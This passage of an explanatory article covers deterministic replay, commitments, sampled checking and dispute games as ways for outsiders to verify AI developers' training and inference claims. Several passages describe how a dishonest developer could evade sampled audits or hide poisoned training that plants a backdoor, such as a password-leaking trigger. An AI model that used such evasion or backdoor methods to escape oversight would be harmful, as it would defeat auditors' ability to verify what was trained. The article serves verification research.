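# Deterministic replay and third-party checks on claims about AI training and behaviour

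## What deterministic replay is and which claims it could check

Deterministic replay means running a computation again from its recorded inputs and comparing the new result with the old one. Programmers have used it to find bugs since at least the 1980s. More recently, researchers have proposed that outsiders use it to check AI developers' claims about their models, since training a model and using it are both computations that someone could, in principle, repeat.

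Suppose a developer launches a language model and says that it trained the model on a listed dataset and that the model got 70% of the questions right on a public test. Customers can use the model only through a website, and they can't check either statement. They have no way to link the listed dataset to the model behind the website. They could ask the model the test questions themselves, but a similar score wouldn't tell them whether the developer had tested this model or whether the training data had included the test questions.

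Publishing more of a model makes it easier to check the model's test scores, but helps much less in checking what data it was trained on. OLMo 2 1B is a small language model whose makers released its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and training recipe. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports testing those weights on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU and getting 26.9, exactly the published score. It is harder to check that the weights came from the published data and recipe, because computers round as they calculate and the rounding varies from run to run. Someone who follows the recipe faithfully still ends up with slightly different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that the claim is false. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, trained their own model, Open-1B, so that outsiders could repeat any step of its training exactly.

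### Prover and Verifier

The Prover is the party that ran the computation and makes a claim about it. The Verifier is the outside party that checks the claim. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses these names for an AI developer and a third-party auditor, but the roles fit other pairs. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the Prover is a company that adapts a model for a paying client, and the Verifier is the client or its delegate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), both are states.

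Choi and colleagues assume that the Prover will lie only if it expects not to be caught. A good checking procedure has a high probability of accepting an honest Prover and of rejecting a dishonest one. They also assume that the Verifier is allowed to see the training data and weights and will keep them secret, which is a strong assumption when the two are rivals.

### Training, one step at a time

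A model starts with random weights. The training program takes a small portion of the data, called a batch, and measures how badly the model predicts it. It then works out in which direction to nudge each weight to do better; the list of those directions is the gradient. A component called the optimizer turns the gradient into an actual change. Now the model has new weights, and the program moves on to the next batch. In the notation of Xia and colleagues, one step is

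T: (S₍ᵢ₋₁₎, xᵢ) → Sᵢ

where S₍ᵢ₋₁₎ is the state before the step, xᵢ is the batch and Sᵢ is the state afterwards. Open-1B took 80,957 such steps over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a Verifier has the state before a step, the batch and the code, it can run the step and see whether it lands on the recorded state.

Training uses random numbers in a few places, such as setting the starting weights and ordering the data. A program computes these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same generator with the same seed produces the same numbers again. Open-1B used a single seed, 42, for the whole run. Recording the seed isn't always enough, because a processor and a graphics chip may use different generators that produce different numbers from the same seed.

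Inference means using a finished model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed, and the model answers a prompt one token at a time. To replay an answer, a Verifier needs the prompt, the weights, the software and its settings, plus the random seed if the software picks at random among likely tokens.

Developers save their progress during training in files called checkpoints. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide to the widely used training library PyTorch, explains that a copy of the weights is enough for inference. Replaying training from a checkpoint also requires the information the optimizer keeps from earlier steps, because the optimizer uses it to calculate later updates to the weights.

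An honest Prover can fail the check if the Verifier receives the weights but not the optimizer's state. Suppose the optimizer keeps a running "velocity" for each weight. At every step it multiplies the old velocity by 0.9, adds the gradient, and lowers the weight by a tenth of the result. If a weight is 1.000, its velocity is 0.5 and the next gradient is 0.2, the new velocity is 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 and the weight moves to 0.935. A Verifier who received only the weight would have to start the velocity at zero, so the new velocity would be 0.2 and the weight would move to 0.980.

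AdamW, the optimizer behind Open-1B, keeps two such running values for every weight. These values are much of the reason that a checkpoint fit for resuming training is larger than the model alone, often two to three times the size by Inkawhich's estimate. Xia and colleagues also store the state of the random-number generator, the position in the schedule that sets the size of the updates, the step counters and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, the rerun can diverge from the recorded run while its weights still look plausible. An outsider who has only the final weights can therefore replay inference but not training. Replaying training requires a full training transcript: the code, the settings, the data in order and a series of complete checkpoints.

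### What counts as the same result

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. For example, a developer might run a training script twice on one graphics chip, with PyTorch's deterministic setting on, and get the same result. However, PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases of the library or across platforms, even with identical seeds.

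Replay between two organisations usually needs to be bitwise reproducible, a stricter standard under which the Verifier's run gives exactly the same bits as the Prover's on an agreed range of machines. Open-1B's range is wide. Gensyn trained the model on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, and an auditor with an Apple computer can replay a step and should match it to the last bit. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for repeatable inference, has a narrower range because it requires operators to fix exact driver versions. Within that range, a check is an equality test between two outputs.

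Some checks, called tolerance checks, accept results that are within a set numerical distance of each other rather than identical. For example, *OVIG* (2026) reruns training on different hardware, compares the gradients, and allows for the drift that occurs even when training is run honestly. Scientists routinely accept such variation. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) finds it reasonable to accept a range of results once researchers understand the numerical issues that cause the variation. But scientists mostly don't expect their colleagues to exploit that range, whereas a dishonest Prover might do so by keeping its changes small enough to pass as drift.

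The National Academies define replication as a new study of the same question with its own data. For example, a second laboratory might gather its own text, train its own model with a new technique, and find the same improvement that the first laboratory reported. The two models would have very different weights, but replication doesn't require the weights to match. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that even two runs of the same procedure end in different, equally valid weights if they begin from different random starting points.

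Replication can support a scientific finding without showing what a particular developer did in a particular run. Replay can check what the developer ran, but it can't show that the finding is correct, because if the code contains a mistake, the rerun repeats it and still matches the original perfectly.

### From debugging to auditing

The idea of replay comes from debugging parallel programs, in which many processes run at once. A programmer can reproduce a crash in an ordinary program by running it again. Rerunning a parallel program often doesn't reproduce the crash, because the outcome can depend on which process reaches a shared piece of memory first. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987), in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*, recorded the order of such events during the original run and enforced the same order in the rerun. They didn't need to store the data that the processes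 exchanged, since each process would compute it again.

AI training is also a parallel computation, so much of the engineering carries over. But while a programmer debugging a program wants the log to be accurate, a Prover may have a reason to falsify it, and could rewrite it after hearing which part the Verifier wants to see. Auditing by replay therefore needs some way to commit the Prover to its records before the Verifier makes its request.

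### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes too, and with a secure function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. A Prover can therefore publish a record's hash now and hand over the record later, and the Verifier can confirm that it is the same record. The published hash is a commitment, which fixes the record without revealing it. Xia and colleagues mix a random value into each record before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess against the published hash.

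A long training run has a great many records, and publishing a hash for each is clumsy. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, reduces them to one. Imagine a run with four checkpoints, C1 to C4, and write H for the hash function and | for joining two strings end to end. The Prover computes:

- h1 = H(C1), h2 = H(C2), h3 = H(C3), h4 = H(C4)
- h12 = H(h1 | h2) and h34 = H(h3 | h4)
- root = H(h12 | h34)

It signs and publishes the root, and nothing else.

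Later the Verifier asks to check the training between C2 and C3. The Prover hands over those two checkpoints, the batches between them, and the hashes h1 and h4, but not C1 or C4 themselves. The Verifier hashes C2 and C3 and combines the results with h1 and h4 to compute the root. If this root equals the published one, these are the checkpoints that the Prover committed to. The Verifier then replays the training by loading C2 and running the recorded steps. It hashes the resulting state and compares that hash with h3.

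The method scales well, because a Prover needs only two extra hashes to show that one checkpoint belongs to a tree of four, and twenty for a tree of about a million records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's federal office for information security, describes a tree of this kind for training records that also covers the settings, the starting weights and a hash of every item of training data.

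A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but a Prover can commit to invented files. Only the replay tests whether the computation happened as recorded. A Verifier will usually replay a sample of the steps, so its chance of catching a lie depends on how many it picks. If the Verifier accepts small differences, it has to compare the checkpoints' numbers rather than their hashes, because two checkpoints that differ only in the last decimal place have completely different hashes.

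### Which claims replay could check

A Prover's claims fall into four groups: how it trained a model, which model produced an output, what an evaluation found, and what the Prover did not do. Replay could directly check claims about training and outputs, but only partly check claims about evaluations and about what the Prover did not do.

Training claims cover the data, the method and the amount of computation. If rerunning the recorded code on the recorded batches turns one committed checkpoint into the next, the Verifier has direct evidence about all three for those steps. The replay does not test the quality of the data, and Berghoff states that his scheme can confirm which data went into a model without showing that they are free of malicious examples. He also acknowledges that the final run may account for only a small fraction of a project's computation, so a replayed transcript supports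 a figure for that run, not for the whole project.

The second kind of claim matters to anyone who pays for a model by the query. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives the example of a provider that cuts its costs by quietly serving a smaller model. If the provider has committed to the weights, a Verifier can rerun a prompt and compare the answers. One match on a short answer is weak evidence, because two models will often both reply "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Matches on long outputs or across repeated checks are much less likely to happen by chance. This check requires repeatable inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six obstacles to repeatability and describes each as fairly simple to remove, but that assessment is based on technical analysis, not on a trial between parties that distrust each other.

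A Verifier can replay an evaluation and confirm the score if the claim specifies the whole setup, which can greatly affect the result. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 using two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A replay could confirm both scores, but it couldn't show which one better describes the model.

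A rerun also cannot fix a bad test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the company dropped the popular programming benchmark because of flawed tests and because the material had leaked into training data. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. Replay could supply some of that trail, because a Verifier that can confirm what went into training can search that data for the test questions.

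That search already involves a claim that something did not happen, and such claims are the hardest for replay to check. Replay can check "We did not train this model on the test questions" if the Verifier can follow an unbroken chain of steps from a random start to the released weights. An exact match at every step rules out an undisclosed batch. Checking only a sample of steps gives much weaker assurance, because Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a change that small.

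How much a Verifier can learn also depends on what the developer discloses. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that combines a signed record of every update with occasional replays to check claims that a run used a given sample or left it out. A Verifier with access to the model and its training data can check either claim. With only the final weights, it can still check that evaluation data stayed out of training. Customers who have only the website or a programming interface can check neither. The practical version of the method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of disguised software running on its own machines.

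Replay alone cannot check the claim "We trained no other model" or a promise to stay under a limit on total computation. A Prover could hand over an accurate transcript of one run and keep a second run secret, and every replay of the first would succeed. A regulator or rival state worried about hidden runs needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as a count of the developer's chips and a record of how heavily they were used.

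## The theory of committing, sampling and recomputing

A Verifier that replays an entire training run needs roughly as much computing power as the Prover spent on it. Few outside parties have that much, so most proposals have the Verifier replay a small random part of the run. The argument that a small part is enough has four premises:

1. The Prover fixes its record before the check begins.
2. The Verifier picks which steps to replay, and the Prover could not have predicted the choice.
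3. Replaying an honestly recorded step gives one right answer.
4. A mismatch is costly to the Prover.

If all four hold, the Verifier will probably catch a Prover that falsifies much of its record, and a Prover that knows this has a reason to be honest.

Suppose the Verifier asks to see the training between steps 4,000 and 4,100, where the Prover used banned data. Without a commitment, the Prover could train for a hundred steps on clean data, hand over the result as if it were the original, and pass the replay. A commitment prevents this because the new files won't match the old hashes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, points out that the Prover also has to commit without knowing which tests the Verifier will run. The Verifier can therefore build up a secret collection of tests, much as nuclear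 inspectors don't disclose all their methods.

A commitment is little use if the Prover knows in advance which steps the Verifier will check. If the Verifier always replays the first hundred steps, the Prover can do what it likes in the rest. The Verifier therefore has to draw its sample at random, after the Prover has committed.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the Prover lied if honest replays sometimes fail. If one honest replay in a thousand fails because of rounding, a Verifier that runs 300 replays has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm against an honest Prover. According to *EigenAI*, two parties without bit-level reproducibility can't settle a dispute with an equality check and have to rely on probabilistic agreement. A tolerance check removes many of the false alarms, but it lets a dishonest Prover hide changes that fall within the tolerance.

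Finally, if nothing happens to a Prover that fails a check, it can keep cheating until a check misses it.

### Berghoff's partial verification

Berghoff's 2020 scheme has a complete and a partial version. In the complete version, the Verifier reruns all the training and can be certain of the result. In the partial version, the Prover saves checkpoints that divide the run into segments. For each checkpoint, the hash tree covers the number of steps so far, the weights, any extra state the optimizer needs, and a list of the data items used to reach the next checkpoint. The Prover signs the root.

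The Verifier then picks some segments at random. For each one, it checks the files against the signed root and reruns the steps, as in the earlier example with four checkpoints. The Prover reveals only the data used in the sampled segments, so most of its dataset stays private.

The Prover must decide how many checkpoints to save. More checkpoints mean shorter segments, which take less computation to replay, but they also take up more storage. Berghoff estimated that a checkpoint, including the optimizer's values and the hashes, would take at most 2 gigabytes for a network with about 134 million weights. Checkpoints of the large models that Shavit had in mind may take terabytes each.

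### The chance of catching a false segment

Let N be the number of segments, K the number that are false, and s the number that the Verifier replays. Assume that replaying a false segment always produces a mismatch. The first segment the Verifier draws is honest with probability 1 − K/N. If it is honest, N − 1 segments remain and K of them are still false, so the second is honest with probability 1 − K/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all s segments are honest, and the Prover gets away with it, is

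P(miss) = (1 − K/N) × (1 − K/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − K/(N − s + 1))

and the chance of detection is 1 minus this product. Berghoff uses the same formula with different letters.

When s is much smaller than N, taking a few segments out of the pool barely changes the odds, and each factor is close to 1 − f, where f = K/N is the false fraction. The chance of detection is then approximately

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

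The true figure is slightly higher, because each honest segment the Verifier removes makes the next one drawn a little more likely to be false.

If 100 of a run's 10,000 segments (1%) are false and the Verifier replays 300, the chance of replaying at least one false segment is approximately 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one segment is false, the chance is exactly 300/10,000, or 3%.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 replays catch one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
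|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | about 290 |

A Verifier can detect widespread deviation by replaying a small random sample of segments. If 1% of a run is false, about 300 replays give a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, whether the run has ten thousand segments or a million. For a million segments, that is only 0.03% of the work. A small sample will rarely catch a single false segment, though, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the Verifier replays. A 95% chance therefore requires repeating 95% of the original computation.

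A Verifier that replays only a sample of segments can miss a few falsified ones. This is a serious weakness, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In Berghoff's example, the Prover falsifies five of 2,500 segments, the Verifier replays 50, and the Prover escapes detection about 90% of the time. Berghoff adds that poisoning so few segments might leave the attack too weak to work.

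However, a Prover can falsify very little of its record and still hide a lot of training. Suppose it records that segment 6,120 contained the usual hundred steps, when it really contained five thousand steps on poisoned data. Only one segment is falsified, so 300 replays will miss it 97% of the time. As Berghoff points out, the Verifier can't be sure how many steps a segment contained without replaying it.

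As a partial remedy, Berghoff suggests sampling more heavily from segments where the weights or the model's performance changed unusually. The Prover could respond by altering the neighbouring checkpoints so that the change looks gradual. But this makes the neighbouring segments false too, and spreading the change over ten segments raises the chance of detection from 3% to 26%.

Cloud storage poses a similar problem, but researchers have found a better solution there. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes how a client can check that a server still holds its data by sampling random blocks. These checks will usually miss the loss of one block, so *Robust Remote Data Checking*, by Curtmola, Khan and Burns, combines them with error-correcting codes, which let the client rebuild a file that is missing a few blocks. A server then has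 to lose many blocks to do lasting damage, and sampling is good at detecting large losses. Ordinary training has no such protection. If the Prover inserts one bad batch, later steps build on the altered weights, and nothing restores the weights that an honest run would have produced.

### Shavit's proposal for large training runs

In Berghoff's scheme, the Prover writes the whole record, and nothing links it to what the chips did. Shavit's proposal adds that link. It is meant for governments that want to enforce rules on companies or on each other, such as a ban on unapproved training above some amount of computation. The proposal is a design with a list of unsolved problems, not a working system.

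In this design, the chip's built-in software pauses the computation at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in that chip's memory. The Prover stores this snapshot. The chip either keeps a hash of the snapshot or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a Prover that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

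The Prover also keeps a training transcript for every run. For each snapshot of the weights, it has to give the Verifier hashes of a transcript that leads to them. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The replay itself takes place on a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The Verifier supplies the hashes and the Prover supplies the actual files. The cluster does the following:

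1. It hashes the files and confirms that they match.
2. It loads a checkpoint and reruns the recorded steps.
3. It compares the relevant part of the result with the chip's snapshot.
4. It reports only whether the Prover passed or failed.

The same cluster can test compliance with the agreed rules, for example by searching a random sample of the data for banned material or running the final model on a benchmark. The Verifier never sees the data or the weights.

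In the third step, the cluster accepts a result close enough to the snapshot, because Shavit expected hardware noise to make two runs drift apart gradually.

Shavit's calculation of how many chips to inspect uses the same mathematics as sampling segments. Solving the approximation above for s gives

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f)

where p is the chance of detection that the Verifier wants. Here f is the chance that a randomly chosen chip both took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it.

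For a Prover that owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations spread over a year would occupy about 315 chips, or 0.315% of the stock. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. So f is about 0.3%, and the inspectors need to examine about 770 chips over the year for a 90% chance of detection. Smaller runs take more inspection to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips, nearly a quarter of the stock.

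Shavit calculates that a Prover who uses fewer chips for longer cuts the chance of detection by less than 5%, while one who uses more chips for less time increases it. Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size across ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that one inspector can check a thousand chips a year and that the Verifier knows where all the chips are. It does not cover undeclared computation on chips outside the system.

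### Fake histories

A snapshot shows what weights a chip held, but a Prover might invent a different history that leads to the same weights. Most simply, it could claim that the snapshot is the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the Verifier can regenerate them and check that they match. This also stops a Prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from where the last one ended.

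Shavit also suggests that the Prover commit to its settings and data at the start of training. The chip logs the hash of this commitment, which proves that the commitment came before the snapshot. When it commits, the Prover doesn't know what the weights will be or when the chip will record them, so it can't work backwards from the snapshot to a false dataset. This is hard to apply to online reinforcement learning, because the model's own behaviour generates the data during training, so the data don't exist when the Prover would have to commit to them.

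Shavit uses the name Proof-of-Training-Transcript for a checking procedure that would solve the problem completely. The procedure would have to accept a true transcript with high probability, and prevent anyone using less than a set amount of computation from reliably getting a substantially different transcript accepted. That amount may have to exceed the computation used in the original run, since a state might be willing to use twice as much to train a forbidden model in secret.

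No such procedure existed when Shavit wrote. The closest was Proof-of-Learning, which also replays selected segments within a tolerance, but other researchers had already found ways to fool it. It was also designed for an easier problem, stopping outsiders from claiming someone else's model, whereas Shavit's Prover knows the true history and can use it to build the fake one.

The detection formulas give the chance that the Verifier picks a false segment, and they hold only if a false segment fails when the Verifier replays it. If a Prover can forge segments that pass, taking more samples doesn't help.

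### Deterring a covert adversary

A 3% chance of detection might still be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is severe. Shavit treats the Prover as a covert adversary, a party that would like to cheat but only if it can still appear honest. Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced this idea in cryptography, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, as a middle ground between two older assumptions: a "semi-honest" party, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a "malicious" party, which may do anything. Protecting against malicious parties takes a lot of computation, and Aumann and Lindell thought it often unnecessary because many companies and institutions can't risk the embarrassment of getting caught.

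The deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures protection. If a party follows a strategy that succeeds in cheating with probability p, the others must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The definition multiplies by p because a party that cheats only one time in a hundred can't get caught more often than that.

Aumann and Lindell's guarantee covers every possible way of cheating, so it is a demanding standard for sampled replay. A Verifier that replays 300 of 10,000 segments has a 95% chance of catching a Prover that falsified 1% of them. In the worst case, however, the Prover falsifies only one segment, and the chance of catching it, which is the deterrence factor, is 0.03. Aumann and Lindell's own protocols reached 0.5 or even about 0.9 with moderate overhead, but for a different task, in which two parties jointly compute something from their private inputs.

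*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, sums up the logic of deterrence as an inequality. Cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but more than 33 times as large if the chance is 3%. The risk grows with repeated cheating, so a Prover that falsifies one segment in each of 20 separate runs, with a 3% chance of detection each time, has about a 46% chance of getting caught at least once.

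The penalty also has to outweigh whatever the Prover keeps. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a caught cheater learns nothing from the attempt. They compare the weaker version to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. Replay after a training run is closer to the weaker version, because by the time the Verifier finds a mismatch, the forbidden model already exists and the Prover can copy it. Shavit's design can reduce this problem by inspecting chips on a rolling basis and setting the threshold lower, so that inspectors find a run before it finishes. But there may be no penalty large enough to deter a state that expects a decisive advantage from the model.

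Deterrence also depends on what the two sides do about a mismatch. They can find the first step on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, but they still won't know why they disagree. As *A system overview* notes, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. A Prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction is less deterred, but the agreement won't last long if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing on how an investigation will proceed, both in advance.

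### What a match proves

When a replay matches, the Verifier has good evidence only that this code, run on these inputs from this starting state, gives this output. After a sampled check, it has direct evidence only for the segments it replayed and a probability for the rest.

The match doesn't show that the data were harmless or the code safe, because the replay repeats any faults in them. Suppose a Prover's dataset contains 200 documents that teach the model to reveal passwords whenever it sees a certain phrase. If the Prover honestly commits to the dataset and trains on it, every replay will match. The Verifier knows which documents to inspect but still has to find the bad ones. Berghoff warned in 2020 that the available detection methods were not reliable against sophisticated attacks.

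The record may also be incomplete. A Prover could hide some of its inference as well as whole training runs. Providers usually process several requests together in a batch, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) notes that a covert adversary could add unreported requests to a batch of reported ones. A Verifier that checks only the text of the reported answers may not detect them.

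### Is determinism necessary and sufficient?

Dunham (2026) claims that determinism, meaning identical output on every platform, is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI, a much stronger claim than any of these proposals need.

The password example is a problem for the claim that determinism is sufficient. A model with that backdoor could run in deterministic software, and anyone could confirm that it leaks the same password on every machine, but most people wouldn't call it trustworthy. One could defend the claim by defining "trustworthy" as "checkable", since there is no agreed definition. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of agreement to deep differences in worldview. But if "trustworthy" only means "checkable", showing that a system is trustworthy doesn't show that it is safe.

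The claim that determinism is necessary has stronger support. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions offline from a stored collection of documents, concludes that exact verification is possible only if inference is bitwise reproducible. None of the software set-ups it measured met that standard. PyTorch's results, for example, varied with batch size on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors.

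Cankaya's work suggests that this variation is less of an obstacle than it looks. A result that changes with the batch size is still deterministic, since the same batch size and set-up will produce the same bits again. If the Prover records those details, the Verifier can reproduce the result exactly, provided the software avoids certain operations whose order varies between runs. Cankaya did this for ordinary inference software, and also reproduced results across several models of Nvidia chip by emulating one chip's arithmetic on another. The rounding errors are then useful evidence, because they reflect the hardware and software that the Prover used.

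So an exact check only needs a computation that is repeatable under recorded conditions, though identical output on every machine would make the Verifier's job easier. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that runs a small language model in whole-number arithmetic. The engine produced byte-identical results on an Apple processor and an AMD processor with different instruction sets. With such an engine, the Verifier doesn't have to know which of the two machines the Prover used.

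Tolerance checks are a further difficulty for the thesis because they can provide evidence without exact repeatability. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which proposes rules for AI agents that use software tools, cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which regenerating a model's output with the same settings gave more than 98% identical tokens. A Verifier that expects 98% of tokens to match and finds that only 20% do has good reason to suspect a different model.

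The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the threshold. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* requires 98% of characters to match for agents that write code, but only 10% for agents that write prose, because the wording often changes even in an honest rerun. Outputs from different providers' models matched on 11.4% of characters on average. That is above the 10% threshold, although the paper describes it as well below the threshold. A Prover that swapped in another company's model could therefore often pass the prose check.

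Dunham's thesis holds only in a narrower form. A Verifier can catch a crude substitution without determinism if it sets the threshold well, but it needs a computation it can repeat exactly to catch a small change by a Prover that knows the threshold.

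## How two parties settle a mismatch

Suppose a Verifier replays some training, gets a different hash from the one the Prover published, and complains to a regulator. The Verifier knows that its own replay was honest, but the regulator can see only that the two hashes differ, and either party could have made a mistake or lied.

Researchers have looked for ways to narrow the disagreement until a judge with very little computing power can check it. The regulator could instead rerun the whole job, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a trusted party had that much computing power, the client could have given it the job in the first place.

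### The verification game

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a procedure called the verification game. It was designed for Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. A Prover defends its result against a Verifier who challenges it. The network acts as the judge because it can be trusted to do very small computations, though not large ones.

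The two parties start from the same inputs and end with different results. So there must be at least one step that they enter in the same state and leave in different states. They find it like this:

1. The Prover publishes a hash of its state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch.
2. The Verifier compares this hash with its own. If the hashes differ, the parties keep the first half. If they match, the parties keep the second half.
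3. They repeat this with the half they kept until one step is left.
4. The judge recomputes that step.

In a computation of a million steps, if the hashes match at step 500,000, the parties next compare step 750,000. If the hashes differ there, the parties compare step 625,000. Ten rounds leave fewer than a thousand steps, and twenty rounds leave one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

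The judge can check the last step without seeing the whole state. Each published hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the computer's memory, so the Prover can hand over the few pieces of memory that the step uses and show that they belong to the state it committed to.

The Prover can also publish several evenly spaced hashes per round. With c hashes, a computation of t steps takes about log t / log c rounds. With 100 hashes per round, a million steps would take three rounds, but the parties would have to put more data on the ledger.

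Lying during the game doesn't help either side. If the Prover's result is false, an honest Verifier always keeps a stretch that starts in a correct state and ends in a wrong one, so the single step left at the end of the search is wrong and the judge will see it. If the result is true, a dishonest Verifier can steer the search to any step, but that step will be correct. A party that refuses to answer loses once it misses a deadline.

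### Refereed delegation

Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the main idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who were solving a different problem. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), a client with a weak computer wants to rent computing power from cloud companies that it doesn't trust. The client gives the same job to several companies and is guaranteed to find the right answer if at least one of them is honest. They call this refereed delegation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying model, a weak verifier with competing provers, to work by Feige and colleagues.

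Refereed delegation needs only one honest Prover, whereas a majority vote picks the wrong answer if three out of five Provers return the same wrong one. The client runs the search between two Provers that disagree, drops the loser, and repeats this with the Provers that remain. An honest Prover never loses, so the client still gets the right answer even if the other four are lying.

Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on real cloud servers. Their journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that takes only one round but works for a narrower class of computations.

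The guarantee fails if every Prover is dishonest. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute starts and the client accepts it. If they give different wrong answers, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts that one. This can happen without a conspiracy, and Arun and colleagues warn about related faults, such as those that could affect two Provers using the same data centre.

When an AI developer and an outside auditor settle a mismatch, the assumption is that at least one of them is honest. That seems reasonable for rival states, which have little reason to cover for each other, but less so when the auditor depends on the developer for its income.

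Teutsch and Reitwießner thought that even one honest checker was too much to assume on an open network, because checking costs money and rarely finds anything. Paying people to check doesn't ensure they do it properly, and a reward for finding errors attracts nobody if there are no errors to find. They would therefore make Provers deliberately submit a wrong answer in about one of every thousand tasks, and pay a jackpot to whoever catches it. They estimated that this would require a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task.

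They also considered having everyone with a stake in the result bring their own trusted verifier. They said this was enough for some applications. A regulator or a treaty partner could probably do this, since it has its own reasons to check.

### How Verde narrows a dispute

Both designs treat a computation as a long series of tiny instructions. Training a model doesn't fit this description well, because the state can take up many gigabytes and each training step contains a huge number of calculations that run in parallel. Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, therefore searches first for the training step where two Provers first disagree, and then for the operation within that step.

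The provers start with the same weights, data and settings. The referee can access all of these but doesn't have enough compute to train the model.

**Finding the step.** Hashing the state after every step would be the simplest approach, but it is slow. Hashing the weights and optimizer values took Arun and colleagues about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. So the Provers save only occasional checkpoints, and create the ones in between if there is a dispute.

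Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each Prover saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first interval where they diverge. The Provers rerun those 400 steps, this time hashing every 20 steps. They then rerun the disputed 20 steps and hash every one. The referee now knows which step is in dispute, and the Provers have each repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the run.

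With N checkpoints at each level, the share of the run that each Prover repeats is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

This is less than 6% when N is 20 and about 1% when N is 100. Arun and colleagues estimate that storing only the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model would take a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. Saving the optimizer's values as well would triple the storage.

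**Finding the operation.** A training step can be written as a computation graph, which lists every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and shows which later operations use its result. Verde's graph covers the whole step, including the gradient calculation and the optimizer's update. Both Provers list the operations in the same order. For each one, they record what the operation was, where its inputs came from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs.

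The checkpoint hash from the first phase is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so a Prover can't change its account of the step between phases.

The referee finds the first record that differs and asks both Provers to reveal it. There are three possibilities:

- **The operation or its connections differ.** The referee looks at the model's specification to see who is right.
- **The inputs differ.** If the input came from the starting checkpoint, only the honest Prover can show that its version belongs to that checkpoint's Merkle tree. If it came from an earlier operation, the Provers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee checks which input matches it.
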